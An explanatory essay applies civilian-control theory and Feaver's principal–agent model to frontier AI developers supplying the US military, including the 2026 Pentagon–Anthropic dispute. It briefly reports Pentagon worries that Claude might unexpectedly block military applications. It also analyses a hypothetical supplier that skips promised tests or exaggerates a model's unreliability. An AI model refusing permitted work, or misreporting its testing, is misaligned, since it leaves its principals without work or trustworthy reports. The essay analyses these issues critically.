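# Civilian control theory and frontier AI developers that work with the military

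## What civilian control is, and how AI developers entered defense work

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected and lawfully appointed civilians have the final say over whether and how a country uses military power. In the United States, those civilians are chiefly the president, the members of Congress and the secretary of defense. Scholars of civil–military relations, the field that studies this principle, have focused on uniformed officers for most of its history. In the last few years, the US military has also begun using general-purpose AI models from a few frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models of this kind. These suppliers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Much, but not all, of the scholarship on generals also applies to them.

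### A military both strong and obedient

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the usual statement of the problem in *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996). A society wants a military "strong enough to do anything the civilians ask them to" and "subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorize them to do". These goals are in tension because a military that can beat a foreign enemy can also coerce the society that raised it.

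In *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, Jessica Blankshain (2020) describes outcomes that range from a military so weak that it collapses on the battlefield to one so powerful that it overthrows the government. Most problems in established democracies fall between these extremes. A military can drain society of resources, drag it into wars it does not want, or resist direction and pursue its own interests. Few people worry about a coup in the United States, but the historian Richard Kohn, whom Blankshain quotes, lists quieter ways for officers to get around civilian authority. They can frame the alternatives to suit themselves, leak information, work through friends in Congress, or carry out an order in a way that defeats its purpose.

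Control therefore requires more than a legal right to give orders. Lindsay Cohn, also in Blankshain's survey, finds that scholars broadly agree on three conditions: civilians must have the institutions and authority to issue orders, they must form those orders free of undue influence, and the military must obey. For a commercial supplier, undue influence deserves as much attention as obedience, because companies lobby and advise the officials who write their orders.

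Feaver argues that in democratic theory civilians' authority does not depend on their competence, so "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge". An AI developer's engineers will usually understand a model better than any official who buys it. On Feaver's view, that expertise gives them good reason to expect a hearing but does not entitle them to make the final decision on how the country uses force.

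### The chain of delegation

Blankshain describes democratic control as nested delegation: the public delegates governing authority to the government, which delegates the use of force to the military. With the American offices filled in, and a commercial AI system added at the bottom, the chain looks like this:

voters → Congress and the president → secretary of defense → armed services → contractor → AI model

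Voters give Congress and the president the authority to govern for fixed terms, and the two divide it between them. The president, with the secretary of defense, controls strategy and the rules for using force, while Congress controls the size, equipment and organization of the forces. The division extends even to minor matters such as the department's name. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 that rebranded the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, as the Department of War, but only an act of Congress can officially change the name (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

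The secretary receives command authority from the president and money from Congress, and passes both down as orders, policies and budgets. The armed services turn these into specific tasks, though in operations the orders go to the combatant commanders, who lead forces drawn from several services. When the services want outside help, they give a contractor a task, payment, access to data and networks, and contract terms. Someone then gives the AI model instructions and information and, if it works as an agent, permission to operate other software. This last step differs from the earlier ones because a model holds no commission, swears no oath and cannot be court-martialed, so responsibility for what it does has to rest with a person or an organization further up.

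Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The agent may have different goals from the principal, and it usually knows more about its own work than the principal can easily find out. Each party in the chain between the voters and the AI model is both an agent and a principal. The secretary of defense, for example, is the president's agent and the armed services' principal.

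The bottom of the chain is more complicated than the diagram in two ways. First, "contractor" often stands for several companies. Palantir, a data-analysis firm, runs the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. According to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), Palantir had built many of the platform's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's model, Claude. The military also used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation to capture Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) cites a senior official who said an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used in the raid. The official was on one side of the dispute, so this account calls for some caution. If it is right, the developer had to ask another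 company what the military had done with its model.

The other complication is that the user gives a model instructions, but the developer's earlier training affects which ones it will refuse. According to Axios, the Pentagon worried that Claude might unexpectedly block some applications. A soldier's upbringing also shapes what the soldier will refuse, but a model's training is designed by a private company that then sells the model to the military.

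Deborah Avant, as summarized by Blankshain, compared the American and British systems and found that divisions within the civilian government can make a military less responsive to civilian pressure to adapt. An agent with two principals can side with the one it prefers. AI developers can do the same, and they can also sue the government, as Anthropic did in 2026, which would be unusual for a serving general.

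### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Public debate about AI companies and the military tends to run together three separate matters:

- whether the government controls the company
- whether democratic bodies (the voters, Congress and the courts) control the government
- whether the company controls itself, including its executives, its staff and its models

The answers can differ. A government might make every supplier follow its contract exactly while hiding from the legislature how it uses the product. A company might keep strict internal rules that no outsider can enforce.

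The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 shows this confusion. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon said in a statement carried by Fortune (2026) that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by limiting the military's lawful use of an important tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

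Both were arguing about government control of the company, and each was partly right. A supplier that declines in advance to sell a product for some purpose is not giving anyone orders, and in a normal market the buyer finds another supplier. But for a time the Pentagon had no alternative. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). When the military cannot replace a supplier quickly, a contractual limit comes closer to limiting military operations, whatever the supplier intended.

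The word "lawful" raises the question of democratic control of the government. A promise to stay within the law protects citizens only as much as the law itself does. Congress writes the law and the courts settle disputes about it. Until they act, the executive branch's own lawyers decide what the law permits, often in secret. A company that accepts the Pentagon's wording settles its own relationship with the government but doesn't change the government's relationship with the public. Someone who distrusts the government's surveillance plans may be glad when a company refuses, but a refusal is a poor substitute for a statute because the company can withdraw it at any time.

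Civilian control gives the final say to civilians who hold public office through election or lawful appointment, and whom the public can ultimately remove. A chief executive's veto over a military use is therefore not a form of civilian control, even though AI executives are civilians in the sense that they are not soldiers. No one elected Amodei or Sam Altman of OpenAI, and voters cannot dismiss them.

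Companies can also influence the people who give the orders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* examined nine AI firms with Pentagon business and found that their annual spending on defense lobbying had grown from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Campaign contributions from the firms and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. These sums are small compared with those of the five largest traditional contractors, and lobbying is legal. Still, Cohn's condition about undue influence concerns this kind of pressure, which would exist even if every company delivered exactly what its contract required.

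### From Project Maven to classified networks

Silicon Valley grew partly on defense money, then moved away from defense work as consumer products became far more profitable. By the 2010s the Pentagon wanted the companies back. In April 2015 Ash Carter, then secretary of defense, announced at Stanford University that the Pentagon would open an office in nearby Mountain View to sign contracts with technology firms in months instead of years. The office relied heavily on "other transaction" agreements, federal purchase agreements that are exempt from the standard contracting rules. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts about 1,700 such awards by the Pentagon in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024.

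The need for a special route reflects the Pentagon's weaker bargaining power with software companies. The Pentagon is practically the only American customer for missiles and aircraft carriers, and it had grown used to setting the terms. But for software companies it was "not even an important minority buyer", said Lauren Dailey, a former procurement specialist at the Mountain View office.

Project Maven was the first serious test of the new relationship between AI developers and the military. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence, at first by analyzing video and images to monitor the Islamic State. Google took a contract, but in 2018 thousands of its employees protested and some resigned, and Google chose not to renew it. That year Google also published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. The protest affected the Pentagon much less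 than it affected Google. Palantir, Anduril, Amazon Web Services and eventually Anthropic carried on the work, and Maven is now a permanent military program.

The companies also dropped or loosened their own bans. In January 2024 OpenAI removed the explicit prohibition on military and warfare uses from its usage policy. Google dropped its weapons ban in 2025. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to a later court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Companies defended military work partly as a democratic duty. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) argued that the people who defend the country should have the best tools available, and that AI with proper safeguards can deter adversaries and prevent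 conflict.

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task instead of answering a single question. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* how more about the deals emerged only after The Intercept sued for the records.

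Adoption since then has followed two tracks, with different suppliers and security rules. For unclassified work, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, with Google's Gemini as its first model. The platform is intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and almost 1.7 million people had used it by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). That figure is a better measure of how many people have used the platform than of how much they rely on it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could match four hours of work on government systems, where the official could neither build agents nor connect the model to an inbox.

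Models on classified networks are used closer to intelligence work and combat. Claude was almost the only model on those networks until the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February and March 2026 and ordered its products removed. Replacing them took time because, Scientific American reported, staff had to remove each integration individually, and any successor had to pass security reviews before being used on a classified system.

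### Who supplies the Pentagon now

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks (DefenseScoop, 2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". The networks handle secret and more sensitive data. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the eight were already under contract, while others were still finalizing the details.

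The eight firms do different jobs. Amazon and Oracle, for instance, matter here mainly because they provide the computing services that other firms' models run on. SpaceX is on the list because it absorbed xAI, the maker of Grok, early in 2026. Reflection is a young developer whose investors include 1789 Capital, a venture firm in which the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists treats that investment as a warning sign of self-dealing. The investment bears more on democratic control of the government than on control of the company.

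On August 31 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). By September both models were also running on Maven. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either, though he had a strong incentive to present the change as a success.

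| Developer | Unclassified work (GenAI.mil) | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, since December 2025 | Agreement announced May 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, since August 2026 | Agreement announced May 2026; in use on Maven by September |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok, since August 2026 | Agreement announced May 2026; in use on Maven by September |
| Reflection | – | Agreement announced May 2026 |
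| Anthropic | Planned, then dropped | In use until the 2026 phase-out |

The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had planned to finish removing them by the end of August but missed the deadline because so many systems used Claude, according to a Korean summary, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which adds that work with Google, xAI and OpenAI had meanwhile grown. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on September 25 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has since asked the full court to rehear the case, according to a mid-October report (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The list of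 suppliers may therefore change again.

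## What the main theories of civilian control say about an AI supplier

Officials who buy an AI model have to decide how far to defer to the company that built it. Scholars have debated the same question about generals since the 1950s, and four answers have shaped that debate. Samuel Huntington (1957) proposed leaving officers alone in their own field in return for their obedience outside it. Morris Janowitz (1960) relied on the values that officers share with the rest of society. Eliot Cohen (2002) wanted civilians to question officers on details and make the final decisions. Rebecca Schiff (1995) favored agreement among the military, political leaders and citizens.

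These theories concern armies, and the early ones barely cover suppliers. Janowitz (1959), in *Sociology and the Military Establishment*, noted that industrial firms act as pressure groups on the military but did not pursue the subject. Applying the theories to AI developers therefore takes some guesswork, and using a single example makes the guesses easier to compare. Suppose a developer tells the Pentagon that its model is too unreliable to select targets without human approval. Anthropic's refusal to allow lethal autonomous weapons raised much the same issue.

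### What "too unreliable" means

The developer's warning combines a measurement with a judgment about acceptable harm. In an invented example, 2 of every 100 targets the model selects are civilian vehicles, so 1,000 selections include 20 wrong targets. If human reviewers catch 15 of them, 5 remain, and reviewing all 1,000 selections at two minutes each takes about 33 hours.

The developer's engineers can probably estimate the error rate better than anyone else, provided they tested the model in battlefield-like conditions. They know much less about how much harm a two-minute delay would do. It would do almost none when planners are choosing a bridge to bomb next week, but it could lead to the loss of a ship when a missile is already in the air. Testing the model can't settle whether sparing those 15 vehicles justifies the delay, because that also depends on the aims of the war, the law, and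 how many civilian deaths the country will accept.

The developer also has its own interests. A warning can protect it from blame if something goes wrong, and a rival that badly wants the contract may be quicker to call its own model reliable.

### Autonomy in exchange for obedience

Under what Huntington called objective control, civilians decide policy and grand strategy and leave operations and tactics to a professional officer corps. In return, the officers serve any civilian group that holds legitimate authority, according to *Book: The Soldier and the State*, a Classics of Strategy essay on Huntington's work. Huntington thought this made a military more obedient and better at fighting, because officers who concentrate on the "management of violence" come to see politics as foreign to their job.

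Huntington contrasted objective control with subjective control, which works by "civilianizing the military, making it the mirror of the state", as *Huntington in Canada* quotes him. He objected that civilians are never a single group, so when they pull the military closer to themselves, one party, class or branch of government usually gains at the expense of the others.

Under objective control, the Pentagon would trust an AI developer's engineers on what the model can do, and the company would accept the government's decisions about how to use it. Huntington's theory predicts that the company would report honestly on reliability and not dispute policy. But objective control requires experts who stay "politically sterile and neutral", and AI developers lobby Congress and argue in public about how governments should use their products. Developers also have many clients, whereas an officer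 has only one, and they can survive without the Pentagon's money.

Huntington's theory has trouble explaining even the armed forces it was written about. He expected that the United States could sustain the forces it needed against the Soviet Union only if its liberal society became more conservative. Classics of Strategy, drawing on Feaver's later work, points out that the country sustained them anyway, while its society grew more individualistic and civilians regularly intruded on military affairs.

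Huntington's history also has problems. He traced American military professionalism to the army's isolation after the Civil War. The historian John Gates checked the army's reports for 1867–97 and found that between 17 and 44 percent of the officers on duty in army commands were serving in the most settled region of the country. Isolation therefore explains less than Huntington thought. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to build professional standards among AI engineers, because those engineers could never live apart from civilian society.

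In *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (1963), Huntington wrote that new technology had made managing violence more complex and that the large permanent forces of the Cold War required new methods of civilian control.

### Where the line between technical and political breaks down

Huntington knew that military and political questions overlap. He held that a commander who makes a decision on military grounds and then finds that it has political implications should defer to the political leaders. But if a statesman gives a "militarily absurd" order that has no political implications, Huntington held that professional standards justify disobedience.

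Risa Brooks's *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) quotes both passages, which lead to opposite conclusions in the AI example. The developer may refuse an order to let the model select targets alone if doing so is simply a technical blunder, but must yield if the order has political implications.

Choosing targets nearly always has political implications, since a wrong strike can kill civilians, anger allies or widen a war. On a strict reading, then, Huntington's permission to disobey almost never applies to the choice of targets. Yet an engineer who has watched the model fail will see the order as technically absurd, and Huntington names no one to decide whether the order is political or technical. That decision settles the dispute, so the Pentagon has every reason to call the developer's warning a policy opinion and the developer has every reason to call it engineering. The political scientist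 John Wahlke made the general complaint in a 1958 review, writing that Huntington had wished away the "really hard political problems" of the subject.

The warning is better treated as both a measurement and a judgment about how much error to tolerate. Officials should accept the measured error rate unless they have better evidence, because an order cannot make a model more accurate. They may overrule the developer on how much error to tolerate, although that does not by itself oblige the company to sell. The two parts are not fully separate, because engineers make choices about harm while they measure. They decide which scenes to test and whether missing an enemy vehicle counts as heavily as striking a civilian one, so an official who accepts the error rate also accepts some of those choices.

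### What a professional self-image can hide

Risa Brooks's main criticism of Huntington is that officers who accept his view that professionals are apolitical by definition may not notice when their own actions have political consequences. In surveys from the late 1990s, 28 percent of elite veterans thought it appropriate for an officer to leave the service over an order the officer believed unwise. By 2013 the share was 63 percent. A general who resigns in protest can turn the public against a decision that belongs to the president, even if the general sees the resignation as purely a matter of conscience. The surveys recorded the opinions of former officers, so they are evidence of changing attitudes, not of widespread disobedience.

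Similarly, a team at an AI developer could make it politically harder for the government to go ahead with a military use by publicly calling it unsafe, and the team may believe it has only reported a fact.

Brooks also argues that a habit of respecting experts' autonomy weakens oversight. During Trump's first term, commanders gained more freedom to decide on raids and air strikes, and less information reached the public. In October 2017 the US command in Afghanistan began to withhold data on the performance and casualties of Afghan government forces. In 2019 it stopped assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled in each district. John Sopko, the inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, complained that nearly every measure of success or failure was now classified or no longer existed. Brooks cannot show that Huntington's book caused any of this, and she allows that Trump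 may have absorbed its ideas from his generals or simply wanted to please the troops. Whatever the cause, her warning also applies to AI developers. If the Pentagon leaves judgments of reliability entirely to the developer, the company chooses the tests and decides which results officials see.

A strict division of labor can also leave nobody responsible for the outcome. Brooks describes commanders who win their battles and then blame civilians for losing the war. After a mistaken strike, a developer could say it had disclosed the error rate, and the Pentagon could say the developer had vouched for the system.

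### Shared values instead of separation

Janowitz thought the separation Huntington wanted was impossible. He agreed that officers should keep out of party politics, but considered other political roles unavoidable and sometimes proper. He expected education and a code of "military honor" to limit those roles. *Military professionalism and civil control* (Larson, 1974) contrasts Huntington's neutral profession, isolated from society and devoted to victory, with Janowitz's politically sensitive one, which belonged to society.

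In *The Continuing Relevance of Morris Janowitz's The Professional Soldier* (2021), Nielsen and Liebert, who teach at the US Military Academy, prefer Janowitz as a guide for training officers. They point to the disappointing results of American operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. They argue that officers must understand the political effects of their actions, because a country ultimately judges its wars by political results.

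In Janowitz's view, a warning can properly mix engineering with politics. Engineers who think about civilian deaths while they design a test are the kind of experts he hoped for. Control comes from the experts' own values, because people who share the public's values will seldom want to do what the public would forbid.

Feaver objected that Janowitz, despite his differences with Huntington, also relied on professionalism to make experts restrain themselves. Feaver later built a theory around monitoring and punishment instead. His objection is even stronger for AI developers, which hire a small group of highly paid specialists and whose executives answer to investors as well as to their own consciences. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018 acted on sincere values, but nobody had established that most Americans shared them. If the Pentagon relied on Janowitz's method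 alone, it would do well as long as the staff and the public agreed, but it would have no other means of control once they stopped agreeing.

### Asking questions and keeping the last word

Huntington's ideas became what Cohen called the "normal theory" of civil–military relations. The National Interest's *Fighting Men* quotes his definition, which holds that control works best when civilians isolate soldiers from politics and give them "as free a hand as possible in military matters". Cohen's book *Supreme Command* examines four wartime leaders who repeatedly broke that rule: Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion.

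Lincoln sent his generals probing letters, and Clemenceau insisted on visiting the front to see commanders at work. According to the Claremont Review of Books, these leaders mastered enough detail to ask uncomfortable questions, but they did not dictate, and they promoted men who disagreed with them. Cohen called this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and know that the civilian will decide. The questions bring assumptions into the open, as the Hoover Institution explains, and must continue throughout a war because the enemy's actions keep changing what is possible and worth attempting.

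Cohen's method suits the AI example well, since it does not require anyone to sort the warning into a technical or a political box beforehand. An official who follows it would ask for the evidence behind "too unreliable":

- How often do trained people make the same mistake?
- Did the tests include bad weather, damaged sensors and an enemy who hides?
- Which errors are most common, and do they cluster in particular places?
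- What could a human reviewer see that the model cannot, and how long would the reviewer have?
- What result would change the developer's mind?

The question about the reviewer may matter most. Elly Rostoum warns in an analysis for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that as AI systems improve, the human role may shrink from judgment to oversight and then to handling exceptions. A rule that requires human approval protects few people if the reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen. If the developer's answers are good, the official may keep the rule or limit the model to targets such as incoming missiles. If they are poor, the official may overrule the company and take responsibility for the result.

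Cohen's evidence is weak because he chose four leaders who are remembered for winning. Leaders who meddled and lost would teach a different lesson. His chapter on American leaders since 1965 is titled "Leadership without Genius", which suggests that the method may depend on rare talent. It would also be harder to apply to a supplier, because a company can plead trade secrets, whereas Churchill's generals had to answer him. The Pentagon would need staff who know enough about AI to recognize an evasive reply, and a second supplier in case the first one withdraws.

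Without such questioning, it is hard to tell whether experts have overreached or civilians have left a gap. Hoffman and Schake (2026), in *A Wake for Objective Control*, raise this doubt about the Pentagon during Trump's first term, when some scholars saw a crisis of military influence. The military may have outmaneuvered civilians, or civilians may have been unresponsive. A supplier that appears to be setting military policy could likewise be filling a gap left by civilians.

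### Agreement among three partners

Schiff's "concordance" theory is the only one of the four that makes ordinary citizens a party to the arrangement. She argued that a military is less likely to intervene in domestic politics when the military, the political elite and the citizenry agree on four matters. The separation that Huntington wanted is one way to reach such agreement, but not the only one. Schiff later extended her theory to what her 2009 book calls "corporate concordance". The last column below shows one possible way to apply the theory to AI developers.

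| Schiff's indicator | In an army | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Social composition of the officer corps | Which groups officers come from | Who runs the company and trains its models |
| Political decision-making process | Who settles budgets, size and equipment | Who settles which military uses to allow |
| Recruitment method | Conscription or volunteers | Whether companies take part by choice or under legal compulsion |
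| Military style | How the military presents itself and how people regard it | How the company presents its defense work and how people regard it |

In the AI example, if all three partners accepted a rule on human approval, it would hardly matter whether the developer's warning was technical or political. Schiff's theory predicts trouble when they disagree, but she developed it to explain armed intervention in politics. An AI developer is much more likely to withhold its product, lobby or sue.

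Concordance theory's record is mixed. Anderson (1998), in *Civil-Military Relations and Concordance Theory*, tested it on Argentina, which had a series of military coups between 1930 and 1983. He found that Huntington's remedy, a separate and professional military, better explained how civilians gained control after 1983, although concordance might help explain how they keep it. He also doubted that agreement caused the outcomes Schiff described, since it could just as well result from years of stable civilian rule. *Contradiction of Concordance Theory* criticizes her account of Pakistan, another country with a long history of coups.

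Secrecy creates a further difficulty, because citizens cannot meaningfully agree to uses of AI on classified networks that they never hear about. An agreement between a developer and the Pentagon would then leave out the third partner, the citizens.

### Party control in China

China is the clearest large example of subjective control. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Communist Party. Xi Jinping, the party leader, chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and political commissars serve alongside military commanders. Through a policy called military-civil fusion, the party tries to make the technology and staff of companies, universities and laboratories available to the military.

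Rostoum describes the relationship between Chinese firms and the state as alignment rather than negotiation. Chinese law requires companies to support state objectives, so they are unlikely to resist defense work and have no legal right to refuse it. Her CEPA analysis describes these legal duties but gives no case of a Chinese developer that objected and was forced to comply. A legal duty to help also does not guarantee that the help will be useful.

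If a Chinese developer found its model too unreliable to select targets, its engineers could still report the problem internally, but the company could not easily turn the report into a public refusal. The party would therefore win any open dispute, but it might lose information, because people who expect punishment for bad news tend to soften it. Direct evidence about Chinese AI companies is scarce, though the army's record gives some support to this worry. In 2024 the party expelled two former defense ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, for corruption. Li had earlier run weapons procurement. In 2025 it expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. Xi was able to remove all three men, but the commissars and party committees that are supposed to watch the army had let them reach the top.

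Huntington predicted that subjective control would also make a military worse at fighting. His prediction remains untested in China, which has not fought a major war since 1979. Subjective control can also occur in democracies, and *Huntington in Canada* applies the term to one. China differs in that its voters cannot remove the party that controls the military. An American administration could take a step in the same direction, without a law like China's, by choosing its AI suppliers for their political loyalty.

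### Is the field watching the wrong institution?

Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, doubts that any of these theories still address the main danger. Brooks, a law professor who once worked at the Pentagon, notes that Trump has removed many senior officers since January 2025 and replaced several with people he considered more loyal. She writes that civilians are firmly in control of the military, but that this has not made American democracy any safer.

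Brooks's deeper objection is that organized armed forces no longer have a near-monopoly on the means of large-scale coercion. They had one when the framers wrote the US Constitution, so it made sense to concentrate on controlling them. But in 2001 nineteen hijackers with boxcutters killed nearly 3,000 people, and in 2021 criminals caused fuel shortages across much of the eastern United States by attacking one pipeline company's computers. Brooks also cites the takeover of federal computer systems in early 2025 to argue that civilian officials can coerce people without soldiers.

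Her example closest to AI is Elon Musk. The US military depends on his Starlink satellites for services ranging from sailors' internet access to Army command systems. Musk declined to provide Starlink service in Crimea for a planned Ukrainian attack on a Russian-controlled target, which gave one businessman a veto over a military operation. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, now also supplies the Pentagon with an AI model.

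Brooks sees no easy way to fix the field's vocabulary. Scholars who define "the military" as only the uniformed services will overlook others who hold power. But if they include everyone capable of large-scale force, they can no longer use the words "military" and "civilian" to distinguish one group from another.

The best reply is that the field's ideas can be applied outside its old boundaries. Feaver treated control of the military as a special case of the general principal–agent problem, in which the agent need not be a soldier. Cohen's questions can be put to an engineer as well as to a general, and Huntington's fear of control by one faction applies to a government that picks its suppliers for loyalty. Brooks herself says that civil–military relations remain an important area of study.

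The reply has limits, because these tools require someone who has delegated a task and can take it back. A ransomware gang is nobody's agent, so police work and better computer security matter more there. An AI developer is the government's agent only for the work it does under contract. Its influence over other customers or public opinion doesn't come from that contract, and the Pentagon has no claim to direct it. The older theories also focus on armed forces that do too much, by seizing power or dragging a country into war, whereas a supplier's strongest leverage is usually its ability to stop supplying.

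## How monitoring and punishment work on soldiers, contractors and AI developers

An official who doubts that an AI developer will keep its promises can monitor the company more closely or punish bad behavior more severely. Feaver's agency theory explains how the two work together. It assumes that civilians and soldiers each act on what they expect the other to do, so it does not depend on officers being loyal or on engineers sharing the public's values.

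### The moves in Feaver's model

Feaver describes a game with four steps. Civilians give the military a task and decide how closely to monitor it. The military then either works, meaning it does what the civilians want, or shirks. The civilians may discover the shirking. If they do, they decide whether to punish it. Economic models of employers and employees usually assume that punishment follows discovery automatically. Feaver dropped that assumption because a president who catches a popular general disobeying may decide to do nothing.

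Feaver set out the theory in full in *Armed Servants* (2003). The six methods of monitoring below come from *Agency Theory*, an essay on whether his theory applies to African democracies. The last column gives possible equivalents for an AI developer.

| Method | For the armed forces | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate less | Detailed plans, rules of engagement | A contract that lists the approved tasks |
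| Build in incentives | Less supervision in return for obedience | Further orders that depend on test results |
| Screen and select | Choosing whom to promote | Tests and security reviews before purchase |
| "Fire alarms" (outsiders who raise complaints) | The press, think tanks, rival services | Journalists, researchers, rival developers |
| "Police patrols" (the principal's own checks) | Audits, hearings, required reports | Audits of usage records and test data |
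| Take the task back | Giving it to another agency | Moving it to another supplier or to government staff |

A fire alarm takes little government staff or time because outsiders do the watching, but it works only if they can see what is going on. Police patrols cover more but take more staff and time. Civilians can also delegate less, but if they plan a campaign down to its tactics, they lose the benefit of the expertise they are paying for. The row on incentives includes Huntington's bargain, which Feaver treats as one of several ways to manage an agent.

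Feaver sorts punishments into five groups. Civilians can monitor more intrusively, cut budgets and privileges, force people out of the service, use military law, or act informally. Informal punishments range from a private rebuke to Stalin's purges of the 1930s, in which the Soviet regime shot thousands of officers.

### What counts as shirking

A hardworking officer can still shirk. MacArthur worked hard in the Korean War, but he wanted outright victory after President Truman had chosen a limited strategy.

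Feaver considers it shirking when an officer takes a decision that belonged to the president, even if the president would have decided the same way. Kohn lists quiet ways officers get around civilian authority, and *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military* (Sulmasy and Yoo, 2007) adds exaggerated estimates of the troops or time a mission needs. Officers can also limit a president's choices in advance. After the Vietnam War, the military came to rely more heavily on reserves, which made it hard for a president to fight abroad without first calling them up and winning broad public support.

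Shirking is hardest to detect when it takes the form of advice. A car owner who can't tell whether the brakes need replacing, for example, has to rely on a mechanic who profits from replacing them. Feaver admits that there is an "exceedingly blurry line" between advising against an action and resisting it. A developer that warns the Pentagon that its model is too unreliable to select targets is working if the warning is honest, even if it is unwelcome, but shirking if it exaggerates the problem to avoid a use it dislikes. The warning may read the same in either case.

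The label also depends on whom the agent is supposed to obey. Sulmasy and Yoo apply the model to military lawyers who opposed the Bush administration's rules for detaining and trying terrorism suspects. Yoo had a stake in the matter because he had advised on those policies at the Justice Department. Some of the lawyers told Congress in 2006 that the proposed trials would deny defendants basic guarantees. The White House saw this as resistance, but Congress is also the military's principal, and it had asked for the lawyers' views. The Supreme Court had already held that the administration's earlier military commissions violated the Geneva Conventions. Feaver's model can predict whether an agent will resist an instruction, but it doesn't show whether the instruction was lawful.

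### When obedience pays

Sulmasy and Yoo give Feaver's condition for obedience in words. The military follows civilian policy when the payoff from doing so exceeds the payoff from following its own preferences, minus the expected cost of discovery. That expected cost is the product of three things: the chance of detection, the chance of punishment after detection, and the size of the punishment. Moving the terms around gives a simpler rule:

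chance of detection × chance of punishment if detected × cost of punishment > gain from shirking

The gain is the extra benefit of shirking over obeying. Suppose an AI developer would gain 10 units by skipping some of the tests it promised to run. Suppose also that the Pentagon has a 50 percent chance of noticing and an 80 percent chance of punishing what it notices, and that the company would lose 40 units if punished.

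0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16

Since 16 is more than 10, the company runs the tests. Now suppose the Pentagon cannot replace the company, and everyone knows it. The chance of punishment falls by half.

0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 8

The company now does better by skipping the tests, although the inspectors are as good as before and the penalty in the contract has not changed.

Better monitoring can make up for some of this loss. If the Pentagon caught every skipped test, the expected cost would return to 16. But if the chance of punishment fell to 20 percent, even perfect detection would produce an expected cost of only 8, and more inspectors could not raise it.

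The rule is a simplification. No one can measure the chances of being caught and punished precisely, and agents act on their own estimates, so a bluff can work until someone tests it. The rule also treats each decision separately, while companies and officers care about their reputations over many years.

Civilians make a calculation too. They monitor closely if they expect to catch enough shirking to justify the expense, and they save the effort if they think the military wants what they want. Combining the two sides gives four possible outcomes:

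| | The agent works | The agent shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Light monitoring** | Both sides want much the same thing | The sides disagree, monitoring is costly, and the agent expects to escape notice |
| **Close monitoring** | The sides disagree, but the agent expects detection and punishment | The sides disagree, and the agent expects detection but little punishment |

*Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) summarizes how Feaver applies this scheme to American history. During the Cold War, civilians and officers often disagreed, but civilians watched closely and officers expected punishment. Later generals remembered that Truman, an unpopular president, had fired MacArthur, a war hero. In the 1990s civilians still watched closely, but the military shirked more. The two sides had moved further apart, and a 1986 law had strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a post the popular Colin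 Powell held early in the decade. President Clinton's awkward relationship with the armed forces also made punishment unlikely.

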